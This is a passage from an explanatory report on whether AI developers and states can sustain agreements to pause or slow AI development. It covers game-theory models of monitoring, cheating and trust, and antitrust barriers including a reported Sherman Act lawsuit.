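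Han and colleagues compare these voluntary agreements with punishing all unsafe development. When punishment is effective and puts little burden on the punisher, punishing everyone discourages risk-taking even where both developers would gain from it. When the burden is heavy, unsafe development remains common in much of the middle range. The agreements reduce both problems, and the results are similar if an outside institution does the punishing.

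These conclusions depend on who bears the harm. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so leaving open racers unpunished can be beneficial. It would be dangerous if the disaster could kill members of the public or ruin the other developer. Players in the model also always detect cheating. In practice, slowing down a developer that cheats might mean cutting off its computing power. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud providers could write pauses into their terms of service, but this would not affect a developer with its own data centres.

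### Why a pause can become harder to sustain

A pause can become harder to enforce even while everyone complies with it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two states that stop improving their AI but continue their safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. If the follower cheats, the leader must discover this and respond before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months.

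In Gan's example, both states keep adding computing power during a pause, doubling it every six months. A follower that starts cheating after two years has 16 times as much as it had at the start and catches up in 5.7 months. The gap between the two states' AI systems stays the same until then, so the leader can no longer use it to judge how much time it has to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's longest tolerable monitoring lag, by contrast, does not shrink as a pause goes on.

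Gan gives each state a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A state that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other discovers the breach in time. A 32% chance of discovery is therefore enough to deter cheating. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to discover a breach, so the states have to pay for more monitoring. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause.

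| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost to each state of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, after which the states can no longer sustain the agreement. If they also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the pause becomes safer and worth more to both, so they can sustain it until month 25.5. If they instead halve the cost of monitoring, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause has less time left than a cheat would need to catch up, so the model no longer applies. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start.

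These dates rest on assumed inputs, and Gan warns against reading them as estimates of how long a treaty would last. He has no evidence to guide the values he gives to a state's survival and its control of AI. If computing power doubled every three months, the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A two-month delay in responding to a discovery would have the same effect. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. No agreement would then be possible unless monitoring became cheaper.

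A very dangerous race can also undermine deterrence. The payoffs above assume fairly mild risks, but in the scenario Gan uses for the rest of his model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than respond to a cheat by racing, so its threat to race is not believable. After about six months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but the states can sustain the agreement only until month 10.4.

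Companies in the same country could share an inspector and rely on courts, which might make monitoring cheaper. But if they were closer rivals than Gan's two states, they would have less time to respond. In the model, the catch-up time stops shrinking if computing power stops growing, so a limit on new chips could help a pause last.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

Courts can enforce contracts between companies, but antitrust law may forbid a contract to slow AI development. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections cover it only partly. The European Union has a similar rule. It fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing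 not to reduce emissions further than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*.

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei, in his September essay, asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the leading companies didn't need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

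By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (previously xAI), alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would require a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that a federal judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, which was still under way. The ruling did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

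The lawsuit shows a problem with conditional pledges. A developer that will slow down only if its rivals do needs to hear that they will slow down if it does, but a plaintiff can present an exchange of such promises as an illegal agreement.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the bid "moat-digging" and suspected that regulation combined with an exemption would protect established companies. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He suggested that existing law already allowed cooperation on safety and offered to meet any company with concerns.

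The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a proposed collaboration. A 2014 policy statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq, however, the statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a joint slowdown would require.

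Outside opinion was also mostly against an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which most of a panel of unnamed antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One argued that a Supreme Court precedent might prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request a ruse. But Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so promote competition.

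Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by changing what they agree on. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies could have emphasised common safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies commit independently and let an auditor tell them about failed tests, though they leave the legal analysis to antitrust specialists. A law requiring developers to pause would remove the need for an agreement between them.

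### When old evidence loses its force

Cooperation that has collapsed can recover if the players come to think that it collapsed by mistake. In *Cycles of Conflict* (2014), the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky model two groups whose members take turns to act. Either group may be hostile, and members of a hostile group always behave aggressively. Members of a group that isn't hostile prefer to cooperate if the other side does, but a cooperative act sometimes looks aggressive. The other side then responds aggressively, the first side does the same, and a conflict begins. Each new player knows how long the groups have been dealing with each other and how the last act looked, but not how the conflict started.

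An aggressive act is stronger evidence of hostility early on than later, when a mistake is more likely to have started a conflict. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is a racing type, and each cooperative act has a 5% chance of looking like a breach. An apparent breach in the first round raises that estimate to 69%. By the fifth round, there is a 23% chance that a mistake has already started a conflict between two conditional developers, so an apparent breach raises the estimate only to 33%. If the developer will risk cooperating at that level, it tries again, and a conditional rival will probably cooperate too.

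In this model, better monitoring makes conflicts rarer but longer. If a cooperative act has only a 1% chance of looking like a breach, players take longer to conclude that a conflict probably started by mistake. With the other numbers unchanged, the first new attempt at cooperation comes after 26 rounds instead of five.

AI development may not leave enough time for trust to recover this way. If a round lasts four months, roughly the time between new models, five rounds take 20 months and 26 rounds take almost nine years. In the scenario Gan uses, AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months. Distrust that began at the start of that period would outlast it. The players in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model can also always try again, but a race between AI developers might end in a disaster or give one of them a permanent lead.

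Developers also know more about the past than the players in this model do, because they have public records of who weakened which pledge and when. Old evidence may therefore not fade, though a change of leadership could still make it less relevant. A shock can also reverse the loss of commitments faster than fading memories can, as the attack on Hugging Face may have done before the new promises of September 2026.

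An investigation might also restore trust quickly. In the earlier example of B's missing safety report, suppose outside evaluators confirmed that B had missed its deadline only because careful testing had overrun. A's confidence could then return to about its original 80%. If they found instead that B had skipped the tests, A would have good reason to pause again only after B accepted a penalty for future breaches.
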